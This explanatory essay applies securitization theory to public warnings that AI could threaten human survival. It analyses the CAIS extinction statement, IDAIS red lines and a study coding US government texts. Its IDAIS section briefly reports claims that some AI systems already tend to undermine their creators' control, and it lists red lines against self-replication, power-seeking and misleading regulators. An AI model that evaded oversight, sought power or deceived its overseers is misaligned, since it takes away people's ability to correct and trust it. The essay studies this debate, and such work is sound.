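# Securitization Theory and the Framing of AI as an Existential Risk

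## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory is an account of how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of survival, and of what people in power can then do that they could not do before. It belongs to security studies, the branch of international relations that deals with war, threats and defence. Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan developed it with colleagues at a peace research institute in Copenhagen from the late 1980s on, so the group is known as the Copenhagen School. In their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson note that the theory spread quickly in most places but never became popular in the United States. Researchers have used it to study migration, epidemics, terrorism and climate change, and lately warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could end or ruin humanity.

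The word securitization names the process in which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival, one that justifies exceptional measures. (Bankers use the same word for bundling loans into bonds. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

### The trouble with widening "security"

During the Cold War, security studies dealt mostly with armies and weapons. By the 1980s a growing camp of scholars, the wideners, wanted "security" to also cover poverty, pollution, migration and human rights, while traditionalists wanted to keep the word for military force. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver did not fully side with either camp. He objected that the wideners had added new topics to the old concept of security without changing the concept itself. They still assumed that security is a condition that exists in the world before anybody talks about it, and that more of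 it is better.

Wæver criticized a proposal by Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, who had built a concept of security on four groups of human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. He called the approach legitimate but argued that individuals have many needs and almost anything can harm one of them, so every social ill becomes a potential security problem. The word "security" then no longer distinguishes some problems from others.

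Wæver also argued that the word "security" is still, at its core, tied to defence and the state. When pollution is called a security problem, people begin to look for an enemy, a line of defence and a government body to hold it. He collected several reasons to think that this would serve the environment badly. Most environmental damage is unintentional, whereas security has traditionally concerned a contest of wills between opponents. The analyst Richard Moss had warned that centralized state action, which suits an invasion, suits few ecological problems. The habit of dividing the world into us and them draws attention to foreign dangers and away from a country's own share of the damage. And security is a conservative idea, in that it defends what exists whether or not it deserves defending. Buzan preferred to make producers, consumers and tax officials count environmental costs in their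 ordinary accounts, rather than give the state emergency powers modelled on war.

Wæver was explicit that a threat such as environmental damage is no less serious for being unintended. His question was how a society should handle it.

Wæver drew on war to explain what sets a security problem apart from other grave problems. A state that loses a war may lose the ability to decide anything else, so the war comes before every other question, and the parties commit everything they have. An issue in any area of life, military or not, can take on the same structure once people see it as a test of whether their state will continue to exist as a self-governing state.

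On this view, a country that faces a threat is secure if it has an answer and insecure if it does not. A country that faces no threat does not think in these terms. Danes, for example, do not consider whether they are secure against a Swedish invasion. It is therefore often better for an issue to return to ordinary argument and bargaining, a movement that Wæver named desecuritization and summed up in the slogan "less security, more politics!"

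### Saying as doing

The theory borrows its account of how an issue enters this category from the philosophy of language. In lectures in 1955, J. L. Austin drew attention to sentences that do something rather than report something. Someone who says "I promise to pay you back on Friday" makes a promise by saying the words, and so creates an obligation that did not exist before. It makes little sense to ask whether such a sentence is true, but one can ask whether it succeeded, for instance whether the speaker was in a position to make that promise. Philosophers call this kind of utterance a speech act. Austin's examples include the "I do" of a wedding and the line in a will that leaves a watch to a brother.

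Wæver treated "security" in the same way. When a minister says that a wave of strikes or a rival's weapons programme endangers the nation's security, the statement appears to report a fact, but it is also an attempt to move the matter into a category where the state claims a special right to use whatever means it needs.

Wæver had Cold War Europe in mind. Communist governments in the East could treat nearly any contact with Western society as a threat to the system's survival, and then block it by any means. Western politicians who wanted change in the East tried to reassure those governments, to remove their excuse for invoking security. In earlier crises, a new leader had called for the restoration of order and won back the party elite. In 1989 nobody wanted to make that call, and Wæver describes the communist collapse as a failed speech act.

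### The model of 1998

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde turned these ideas into a method that other researchers could use to distinguish securitization from ordinary political attention. The model begins with a securitizing actor, the person or body that declares something to be under mortal threat. In 1995 Wæver had mainly envisaged states and their elites in this role. The book also includes bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups, although an actor with official authority starts with a large advantage.

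The actor presents something as an existential threat. In securitization theory, this term means anything that someone presents as endangering the survival of a particular thing. What counts as survival depends on the thing. A state, for example, ceases to exist as a state if it loses its sovereignty, even if all its citizens live.

The referent object is the thing under threat, and it must have a legitimate claim to survive in the eyes of those concerned. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an encyclopedia-style entry on the theory, lists candidates for each of the book's five sectors. The referent object is usually the state in military matters, and in politics it may be sovereignty or a form of government. It can also be an economy, a single industry, a nation or a religious community. In the environmental sector, it can be anything from the planet's climate to one local species.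 Buzan and Wæver later added the term macrosecuritization for cases above the level of the state, where the referent object is a civilization or humankind.

The audience is the group whose acceptance the actor needs. It may be the public, a parliament, or a small circle of generals and officials. The actor wants their consent to exceptional measures (also called emergency or extraordinary measures), which break or bypass the rules that normally bind political actors. Governments have used the word "security" to justify force, secrecy, conscription and limits on rights that they otherwise treat as untouchable.

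The book places every public issue on a scale. Non-politicized issues are at one end, and the state leaves them alone and few people argue about them. Politicized issues, in the middle, are part of public policy. Governments make decisions about them and spend money on them, and the public can contest the result. This is normal politics, which includes open debate, bargaining, legislation and regulation under the usual rules. Securitized issues are at the far end. Securitization, in the book's words, is "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". Issues move in both directions over time. An issue can cause a good deal of alarm and still remain within normal politics, as when a minister gives a frightening speech and a consultation and a bill follow.

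### Moves that succeed and moves that do not

A statement that presents something as an existential threat is only a securitizing move, which anyone can make. Securitization happens if the audience accepts the move, and many moves fail. Failure can also weaken an actor's authority beyond the particular dispute, because the actor declared the matter vital and then could not prevail.

Three "facilitating conditions" make an audience more likely to accept a security claim. First, the claim should follow the usual form of a security argument, with a threat to survival, a point after which it will be too late, and a way out. Second, the speaker should have standing with the audience, as a defence minister does on troop movements. Third, features of the threat itself, such as tanks at a border or a history of hostility, can make the claim easier to believe. Because the theory is about language,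 material conditions matter in it only insofar as they help or hinder persuasion.

Securitization theory is weak on how to tell whether an audience has accepted a threat. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the research, calls the original criteria rather vague. The 1998 book requires only that the threat resonate enough for emergency measures to be justifiable. The measures need not be used, as long as the audience would now tolerate them, but it is unclear how a researcher could observe this. One proposal treats a change of policy as the sign of acceptance. However, policies change by degrees, and the proposal does not specify how large a change would count.

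The theory has never fully resolved whether declaring something a security problem is enough to make it one, or whether an audience must also be persuaded. In 1995 Wæver wrote as though security worked like a promise, which exists as soon as the speaker makes it. By definition, he held, something is a security problem when elites declare it to be so. By 1998 an audience had to be convinced first. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on the repetition of ambiguous phrases, uses Austin's vocabulary to describe this shift. Austin separated what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning, from what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as alarm or agreement. The 1998 version, in which a speaker argues and an audience accepts, looks like a case of bringing something about. Stritzel (2007) also found several internal tensions in the theory and treated the act of declaring and the social process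 of persuading as almost separate centres of gravity.

The later version is more useful for studying real cases because it allows for failure that an outsider can see. It also requires evidence about listeners, so a study that collects only speeches can identify securitizing moves but not whether they succeeded.

### Terrorism and road deaths

Far more people die in traffic accidents each year than in terrorist attacks. Yet societies accept road deaths as a given, as Critical Legal Thinking observes, and have treated terrorism as a supreme threat since at least September 11, 2001.

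The model closely fits the American response to the September 11 attacks. President George W. Bush and his government were the securitizing actors, and they presented terrorism as the existential threat. The referent object was the nation and, in major speeches, also freedom and civilization. The audiences were the public and Congress, which authorized military force within days with one vote against. The exceptional measures included detention without trial, mass surveillance and two decades of war.

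Road accidents kill many people, and officials and campaigners work on the problem, but no one with authority says that it threatens the nation's survival. Governments therefore deal with it through speed limits, seat-belt laws, crash tests and road budgets, and people complain about these measures as they do about other policies. The issue is thoroughly politicized but has not been securitized.

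The theory's vocabulary also helps to examine the word "global", which speakers often apply to terrorism. E-International Relations' introductory text *Securitisation Theory* points out that suicide bombings worry some people much more than others. Naming the referent object means asking whose security is at issue.

The comparison shows only that the number of deaths does not determine how a society treats a danger. Writers who use it also tend to imply that the response to terrorism was excessive, which requires a separate argument. Terrorists plan and adapt, and they may one day get worse weapons, so the number of past victims is a poor measure of what they might do next.

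### The debt to Carl Schmitt

The distinction between normal politics and the exception has an awkward origin in the work of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt argued that no constitution can list every emergency in advance or prescribe a response to each, so somebody has to decide that the ordinary law no longer applies. He defined the sovereign as whoever can make that decision.

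Securitization theory resembles Schmitt's account of the exception in that a decision creates the emergency and loosens the rules. Baele and Thomson cite Jef Huysmans, who compared the two in 1998. Schmitt defended the power to declare an exception, but the Copenhagen authors distrust it. They see securitization as a narrowing of political argument and would usually prefer that securitizing moves fail. Critical Legal Thinking describes their theory as an inverted and critical version of Schmitt's.

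Another difference is that a securitizing actor needs an audience's agreement, at least in versions of the theory from 1998 on, whereas Schmitt's sovereign can act without anyone's. Wæver's 1995 text is closer to Schmitt. It quotes Thomas Hobbes on the sovereign's right to judge both the dangers to peace and the remedies, and concludes that those who run the state can easily abuse this right and that little can prevent it.

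### Context and routine

Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist who began publishing corrections to the model in 2005, shifted the emphasis from the speaker to the situation. In his account, actors and audiences securitize an issue together, under particular circumstances and with unequal power, using metaphors, images, stereotypes and emotions as well as declarations. He also drops the requirement that the outcome be exceptional; it can be a policy designed to block the threat. With Léonard and Ruzicka, he advises researchers to look for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers somebody to act. Their example, taken from the scholar Paul Roe, is the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to win the public's moral support, but Parliament's formal agreement was enough for the war to go ahead.

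The Paris School departs further from the original theory. Its best-known figure is Didier Bigo. Croft's *European non traditional security theory* names him and Huysmans as promoters of "insecuritization" theory. These scholars study the daily work of security professionals. Border forces put up fences, police link their databases to records unrelated to crime, and new agencies hold meetings and hire specialists. Such routines can put security measures in place without a dramatic speech, and over time they teach the public to see issues such as migration as dangers. Studying them reveals much that a search for speeches would miss, but it makes the concept of securitization less precise. If routine work can turn an issue into a security matter without a claim or an audience, it is hard to say when an issue has *not* become one. Balzacq and his co-authors treat the Paris School as related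 to securitization theory but not as a branch of it.

### Two meanings of "existential"

The word "existential" has a separate history in another literature. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. By this definition, a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed no one, while a war that killed hundreds of millions would not if humanity recovered.

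Calling something an existential risk in Bostrom's sense makes a claim about the world, which is true or false regardless of who makes it. A giant asteroid on course for Earth would be an existential risk even if no telescope had detected it. It would not yet be an existential threat in the Copenhagen sense, because nobody would have presented it as one.

Something can also be an existential threat in the theory's sense without endangering the human species. A Danish politician who says that European integration will finish Denmark as Danes know it, for example, presents integration as an existential threat to national identity. The theory uses "existential threat" to describe the role something is given in an argument, whether or not the danger is real, much as "defendant" describes a person's role in a trial, whether or not they are guilty.

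In claims about AI, the two meanings tend to appear in the same sentence. A researcher who writes that AI could cause human extinction makes a claim of Bostrom's kind, which evidence and argument can strengthen or weaken. When the same sentence is presented to a legislature, it may also work as a securitizing move, with AI as the threat and humanity as the referent object. Showing that it works this way does not settle whether it is true.

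## How warnings about AI are worded

The best-known warning about AI and human survival is a single sentence of 22 words. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organization in San Francisco, released it on May 30, 2023, signed by prominent computer scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The statement is short enough to compare piece by piece with the Copenhagen School's model.

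The one-sentence "Statement on AI Risk" (2023) names extinction as the danger and AI as its source. It does not use the word "humanity", but most readers will take it to mean human extinction, so the referent object is humankind. It does not explain how extinction would come about, so it covers both a system that escapes human control and people using a system to design a disease.

Besides a threat, a typical security argument includes a point of no return and a way out. The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk (2023) sets no deadline. "Mitigating" a risk means making it smaller, and the signatories ask only that this be a "priority", without saying who should act. A government could comply by funding a research institute or by seizing data centres.

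The word "alongside" in the CAIS statement is also modest. For Wæver, a security issue comes before every other question, whereas the CAIS signatories ask only for AI to join an existing list of risks. The others on the list, pandemics and nuclear war, are grave, which makes the comparison persuasive, but they don't imply one kind of politics. Governments have responded to nuclear weapons with secrecy and emergency planning but also with decades of treaty negotiation, and to pandemics with lockdowns but also with routine vaccination and disease monitoring. Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the quarrel between researchers who work on AI's present harms and those who fear a future catastrophe, and lists faulty nuclear analogies among the first group's complaints.

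The texts that CAIS published alongside the sentence suggest that it wanted to start a discussion, whereas in securitization theory a successful security claim tends to cut discussion short. The headline of the press release puts the risk on the same scale as nuclear war and leaves out pandemics. Below it, Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, recommends guardrails, new institutions and international cooperation, all of which ordinary politics can supply. In the preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, CAIS explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it hopes to "open up discussion". In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the sentence on the web forum LessWrong, CAIS hopes to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of positions that people can take in public without seeming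 outlandish.

### Red lines and a prohibition

Scientists who meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have been far more specific about what they want. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang began the series in October 2023 to bring Chinese and Western researchers together. IDAIS's overview of the meetings, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, summarizes the first statement, from a meeting near Oxford, as a call for global action to keep uncontrolled AI development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity".

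IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), produced at the next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, contains every part of a security argument. It warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", which names humanity as the thing under threat and sets a loose deadline. The way out it proposes is a set of red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Nor should any system be able to mislead its designers or regulators about how close it is to crossing these lines. The signatories compare their task with that of the Cold War, when, they say, cooperation between scientists and governments helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe.

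The proposed remedies are mostly regulatory. The Beijing signatories want governments to register the largest models and training runs immediately and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit. Developers would have to prove that their systems will not cross the red lines, and at least a third of AI research budgets would go to safety.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, written in Venice in September 2024, warns that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time" and asks for "emergency preparedness" agreements. Yet it also calls for developers to submit safety cases, which are quantitative arguments that a design is safe, and notes that these are common practice in other safety-critical engineering.

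The later statements deal with nearer dangers. In Shanghai in July 2025, the participants wrote that some AI systems already show a "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. In London in 2026, they turned to people who misuse AI. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they expect attackers with little technical skill to gain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year, which would endanger critical infrastructure and national security. The London warning has human adversaries and a short deadline, so its form is closer to a classic security claim than the Beijing text's. However, it mainly seeks to protect infrastructure and national security rather than the survival of the species. The university's summary mentions the loss of control over AI systems only at the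 end, as a challenge still ahead.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This is a much stronger demand than making AI risk a priority. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the statement, released it on October 22, 2025, and later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presents it as building on earlier open letters, including the one-sentence statement of 2023.

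The CAIS sentence describes a threat to survival but proposes no measure, while the core of the 2025 statement proposes a measure and leaves the threats to a separate paragraph of context. That paragraph lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment first, then losses of freedom, dignity and control, and finally national security risks and possible human extinction. A person who doubts that AI could kill everyone can still sign because of the other concerns.

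Legislatures often prohibit things, so whether the prohibition proposed in the 2025 statement would be an exceptional measure depends on how governments imposed it. Even a strict statute would belong to normal politics if it passed after open debate, but military strikes on another country's data centres would not. In March 2023, as Bristow and colleagues recall, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The 2025 prohibition has no fixed term and would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and strong public support. The lack of a fixed term makes it severe, but requiring public support gives the public a say that emergency government usually takes away.

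### Threats and risks

The word "risk" appears more often than "threat" in most of these texts. The difference matters in security studies, largely because of *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, an article by the political scientist Olaf Corry (2012). Corry claimed that talk of risk follows its own logic. He was replying to writers who had argued that risk was becoming the new form of security, in which governments make exceptional measures permanent and aim them at hypothetical dangers.

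Corry defines a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as a set of conditions that make harm possible. An enemy fleet off the coast is a threat, and the defenders try to sink it or drive it away. A low-lying town behind an old sea wall is at risk, even though nobody is attacking it and the flood may never come. The sensible response is to raise the wall, stop building on the lowest ground, and keep inspecting both for as long as the town exists. Corry calls presenting an issue as a risk "riskification" and classes it as a separate speech act from securitization, one that leads to long-term precaution.

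An AI system trying to take over a power grid would be a threat, whereas a race between companies to train systems that nobody knows how to test would be a risk, even if no system ever misbehaved.

Riskification can occur in one part of a policy and not in another. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* reports signs of it in the Netherlands' plans for water but not in those for heat and drought.

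*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) examines how far adaptation to climate change had become a security matter. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a three-way scheme from that work for texts about AI.

| | Threat-based | Risk-based | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers present the issue | Direct harm to something whose survival they value | Conditions that could lead to harm to something governable | Something governable, which people can measure and change |
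| What they propose | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions, such as safety margins | Trade-offs |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the middle column "risk-based securitization". Corry would object, because he introduced riskification to keep it separate from securitization. He has the better case if securitization requires a threat to survival and an argument for exceptional measures. Readers may also imagine emergency powers when they see that the White House "securitized" AI in 2023, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mean that it treated AI as a problem for regulators.

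Who or what needs protection is a separate question from whether speakers treat the danger as a threat or a risk. The study draws here on a book about climate policy in four countries. According to IBEI's *The securitisation of climate change*, the referent object in the book's framework can be a territory, individuals or the planet, and speakers can treat a danger to any of them as a security threat or as a risk. A text about AI can therefore treat a danger to all of humanity as either one.

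Riskification also has drawbacks. It requires somebody to watch a risk permanently, whereas an emergency may end. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer it to threat-based talk, but they warn that it can spread a vague and constant sense of insecurity and lead people to police themselves.

### A study of 25 texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which also paid for their research. They collected 25 speech acts, mostly documents and public statements, from US government bodies, from technical and scientific organizations, and from two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They found the government texts by searching official websites for documents that explicitly discuss AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats.

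The researchers then labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" or "regulation". They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. They counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together, and considered who had written each text when interpreting the results.

"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 occurrences, followed by "risk" (1,135) and "control" (659). Other codes included "militarization" (575), "regulation" (457), "protection" (388), "threat" (383), "impact" (293) and "adversary" (255). "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times. "Catastrophic" occurred with "control" 41 times, with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization". In these texts, talk of catastrophe tends to appear near talk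 of regulating or controlling AI rather than militarizing it.

The authors conclude that some American officials' documents on AI describe an opponent, urgency and a military response, while others describe diffuse dangers that agencies should manage. Only two of the 25 texts had no security framing. One was a September 2024 speech by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, at an event on AI and sustainable development.

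Their main illustration compares President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress. "Militarization" made up 1.60% of codings in the order and 10.67% in the commission's report, while "regulation" made up 20.32% and 3.34%. "Risk" accounted for another 42.24% of the order's codings. They attribute the difference to institutional roles, arguing that security bodies look for threats because that is their job, while the White House and civilian departments look for things to regulate.

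They also consider a political explanation, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the evidence inconclusive because Trump's orders differ. His February 2019 order has a section on protecting the American advantage in AI, but his December 2020 order, on AI within the federal government, is closer to the language of risk.

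Technical and scientific groups mostly spoke for humanity. Among these, the study classes the IDAIS statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice as risk-based macrosecuritization and the one-sentence CAIS statement as threat-based macrosecuritization. The exceptions, which spoke for a nation or an alliance, included the conservative policy agenda Project 2025 and *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner warns the "free world" about China.

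### What the counts can show

The order and the commission's report differ greatly, as one would expect from the two institutions. It is less clear which of the commission's reports was coded. The study cites the interim report of November 2019, but its count of 696 references to China is very high for an interim report and would more easily fit the final report of March 2021, which runs to more than 750 pages. This doubt hardly affects the institutional explanation, because the commission's subject was national security in both years. It does affect the political explanation, which would not predict a threat-based document under Biden, when the final report came out.

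The search was for government documents that connect AI with security or risk, so the finding that nearly all of them do cannot show how common such documents are in everything American officials write about AI. The total counts also depend heavily on document length, because a long report can add hundreds of codings and the CAIS sentence only a handful. The article does not give the number of texts in each group or report any check on whether a second coder would have assigned the same codes.

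Word counts also tend to measure a text's subject rather than its author's aims. The highest reported share of "militarization" in any single document, 43.7%, belongs to *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service. The report is part of normal politics, since the office briefs members of Congress so that they can debate and legislate. It is full of military terms because its subject is military AI. Word counts can also miss legal force. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require reports from AI companies, even though the order looks like ordinary regulation.

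The study is meant to cover the United States, but the signatories of the IDAIS statements come from China, Europe and North America. The methods section credits the statements to CAIS, but the Safe AI Forum, a different body, organizes IDAIS. Without the three IDAIS statements, the finding that American technical groups speak for humanity would rest on fewer documents. A corpus of this kind also leaves out foreign leaders. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* reports a public speech in which Xi made his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Its commentators doubt that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by "loss of control", but the speech is still relevant to whether only scientists talk this way.

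The finding about humanity may also come partly from coding texts too broadly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells hold that even writers who reject the existential framing portray humanity as threatened. Their example is a 2024 essay from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose author tells readers not to call AI an existential threat. In the sentence they quote, he wants policymakers to regulate the real risks of AI applications instead of fictional ones, and he does not mention humanity. If this counts as speaking for a threatened humanity, almost any critical article about AI probably would too.

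### Is the extinction sentence threat-based?

The paper calls the CAIS sentence threat-based for three reasons: it presents AI as a danger of extinction, calls for urgent action beyond conventional risk management, and puts AI next to dangers that have justified exceptional responses in the past.

The statement warns of extinction, which is the best argument for calling it securitization, but it does not call for urgent action. "Global priority" suggests importance, yet the signatories set no date and propose no action, so they cannot have gone beyond conventional risk management. Their comparison with pandemics and nuclear war can support a vaccine programme or a treaty as well as a state of emergency.

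The label also fits poorly with the study's own method, which identifies threat-based talk by explicit threat language and urgent calls to act. The CAIS sentence uses the word "risk" twice and never uses "threat". But it does not fully meet the criteria for riskification, because it does not discuss the conditions that make the danger possible. It is better described as half of a securitizing move, because the signatories declare that survival is at stake but leave others to decide whether this calls for exceptional measures. That may have helped CAIS gather so many names, since people who would never agree on a policy could still sign a 22-word sentence.

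Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Beijing statement as risk framing because they read the IDAIS scientists as wanting AI on government agendas without extraordinary measures. But later in the same article, they argue that a system in which governments register, monitor and control all AI above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. The Beijing signatories ask for much of this system. They want AI above a threshold to be registered so that governments can stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.

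The two judgements conflict, and the later one should probably be dropped. Regulators already license medicines and aircraft and can withdraw them from use, and this is generally seen as normal politics. A demanding measure becomes exceptional when it breaks the usual rules, for example by bypassing the legislature or the courts. By that test, the Beijing proposals are strict regulation, and the study was right to classify them as risk. The test also counts against the study's label for CAIS, which proposed nothing that would break the rules.

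### A different test for warnings

Securitization theory covers whether an audience accepts a warning, but not whether the audience has good reason to. In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) draw on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to address the second question.

Habermas distinguished speech that aims at mutual understanding from strategic speech, which tries to influence listeners by something other than the better argument, such as a hidden agenda or the speaker's authority. Speakers who aim at mutual understanding claim, at least implicitly, that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms they share with their listeners. Listeners can challenge each claim, and if one fails, they can treat the speech as strategic.

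Westerstrand and colleagues apply these tests to what they call the Existential Threat Argument, which holds that AI that surpasses human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could lead to human extinction if people fail to control it. They first dispute the argument's truth, saying it assumes that intelligence arises from matter alone, so that engineers could reproduce it by copying how the brain works. Following the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, they reply that this attributes to the brain abilities that belong to a whole living person. They argue that understanding comes from having a body and sharing a life with others, whereas a language model only calculates which words are likely to occur together.

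An argument about consciousness and meaning is a weak basis for attacking the warnings, because it does not show that AI could never do catastrophic harm. A program that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whether or not it understands what a hospital is. The critics who make this argument also acknowledge that many philosophers and neuroscientists defend the premise they reject, so at most they have shown that the premise is open to dispute.

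The article's account of what such talk does is more convincing. It argues that people who control a public discussion can influence what others know and believe, and therefore what they do. When company leaders warn of superhuman machines, they also advertise how powerful their products may become. Such warnings can draw money and attention away from addressing discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes. Despite what its title might suggest, the article claims that talk about a technology affects how people build, regulate and use it, not that words create the danger itself. The Copenhagen School would agree with much of this, but it does not judge warnings by whether they are true.

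Sincerity is difficult to judge from a text because an honest warning and a cynical one can have the same wording. The argument that Westerstrand and colleagues criticize also differs from the statements that scientists have signed. Signing the CAIS sentence did not mean claiming that superhuman AI is inevitable, and the Beijing signatories wrote "may" and "could". The complaint that these warnings concern a hypothetical technology also fits the 2023 statements better than the 2025 Shanghai statement, whose signatories base their case on the behaviour of existing systems.

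Bareis and Ackerl argue that the narrative of catastrophic AI already shapes policy decisions and is locking in political choices. Their claim is about how the warnings affect their audience, so studying the wording cannot settle it.

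## Who gives the warning and who has to accept it

*The Audience in Securitization Theory* (Wertman and Kaunert, 2022) distinguishes two parts of an audience's acceptance of a securitizing move: belief in the threat and support for exceptional measures against it. An audience can have either one without the other. A senator may believe that AI could kill everyone and still vote against emergency powers over data centres because she distrusts whoever would hold them. Another may vote for those powers to please his party without believing the warning.

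Most listeners cannot check a claim about what a future AI system might do, so they judge the person who makes it. Wertman and Kaunert write that a securitizing actor has to be an "epistemic authority", someone whose knowledge the audience trusts. Nobody has settled authority on whether humanity would survive advanced AI, and scientists, campaigners, company heads, employees and politicians all compete to be believed.

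### Whose consent counts

According to *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Wæver himself acknowledged that the term "audience" needs a better definition. Many later writers start from the distinction Balzacq drew in 2005 between moral support, which a government seeks from the public, and formal support, which it needs from whichever institution has the legal power to authorize a policy. Balzacq wrote that states "can do without the UN Security Council" but need their legislatures to launch a war.

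Other writers have added more audiences. Mark Salter distinguishes at least four settings (elite, technocratic, scientific and popular) and argues that each has its own standards for a persuasive argument. His example is Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme meant to find terrorists by searching very large databases. In 2003 the defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee all supported it, but the Senate rejected it and the securitizing move failed.

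Sarah Léonard and Christian Kaunert sort audiences by their role in policymaking: fellow decision-makers, specialists who respond to arguments about evidence and efficiency, and the wider public, which takes part through elections and campaigns. They use this scheme to explain why Britain failed in 2003 to win support for holding asylum seekers in processing centres outside the European Union. The British government had not persuaded its own political elite, its asylum specialists, or the governments and publics of other member states.

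Wertman and Kaunert object that such lists of audiences can grow without limit and do not explain why a government can ignore one audience but not another. They propose two types. A legal audience is one whose approval the state's rules require, such as a parliament that must vote on a war. The support of a political audience matters because the actor, or the audience itself, believes it does. They also warn against looking only at parliaments. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia wanted American troops to protect his kingdom, but first had to consult the religious establishment and obtain a fatwa.

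The legal audience is more useful for research than the political audience, because anyone can look up who has to approve a measure. The political audience is harder to identify. After a government fails to get its way, it can always find some group it neglected, so the theory can explain any failure.

Rita Floyd would resolve the theory's tension between declaring and persuading by dropping the audience. She calls the audience "a normative concept in analytical disguise" because it expresses how Wæver thinks security policy should be made and does little to explain how governments make it. Her criticism is strong for governments that act by decree or in secret, but weaker for AI, because most of the people who give the warnings cannot carry out any measures themselves and must persuade someone who can.

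Côté (2016) compares 32 empirical studies in *Agents without agency* and argues that audiences help decide what security means, beyond saying yes or no. Such an audience may accept that a danger exists but reject the speaker's remedy, or choose its own.

### Scientists, campaigners, employees and politicians

Academic scientists have the clearest claim to know how AI systems behave. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, also holds an official post as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. But his knowledge of AI systems gives him no special authority on how governments should respond. His recommendation that they license the most advanced systems is a political proposal, which a lawyer or an economist may be better placed to judge.

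Campaigners depend heavily on the authority of others. The Center for AI Safety collected the signatures of famous scientists and company heads for its 2023 extinction statement, and few legislators would have noticed it without those names. Campaigners can also help write laws. According to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), the same organization helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for advanced models, set up an oversight board and made companies legally liable. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Both the legislature and the governor were legal audiences, and the governor's refusal was enough to stop the bill.

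Employees of AI companies entered the debate as a group in July 2026 with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their authority comes from working on systems that outsiders have not seen. Unlike the heads of their companies, they cannot order anyone to slow down, so it makes sense for them to appeal to the public and governments. They may risk their careers by signing, although many hold shares in the companies they criticize.

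Politicians have less technical authority than any of these groups, but they can turn a warning into policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the center's phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech to support their claim that the narrative influences policy. They add that in October 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the working groups on the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

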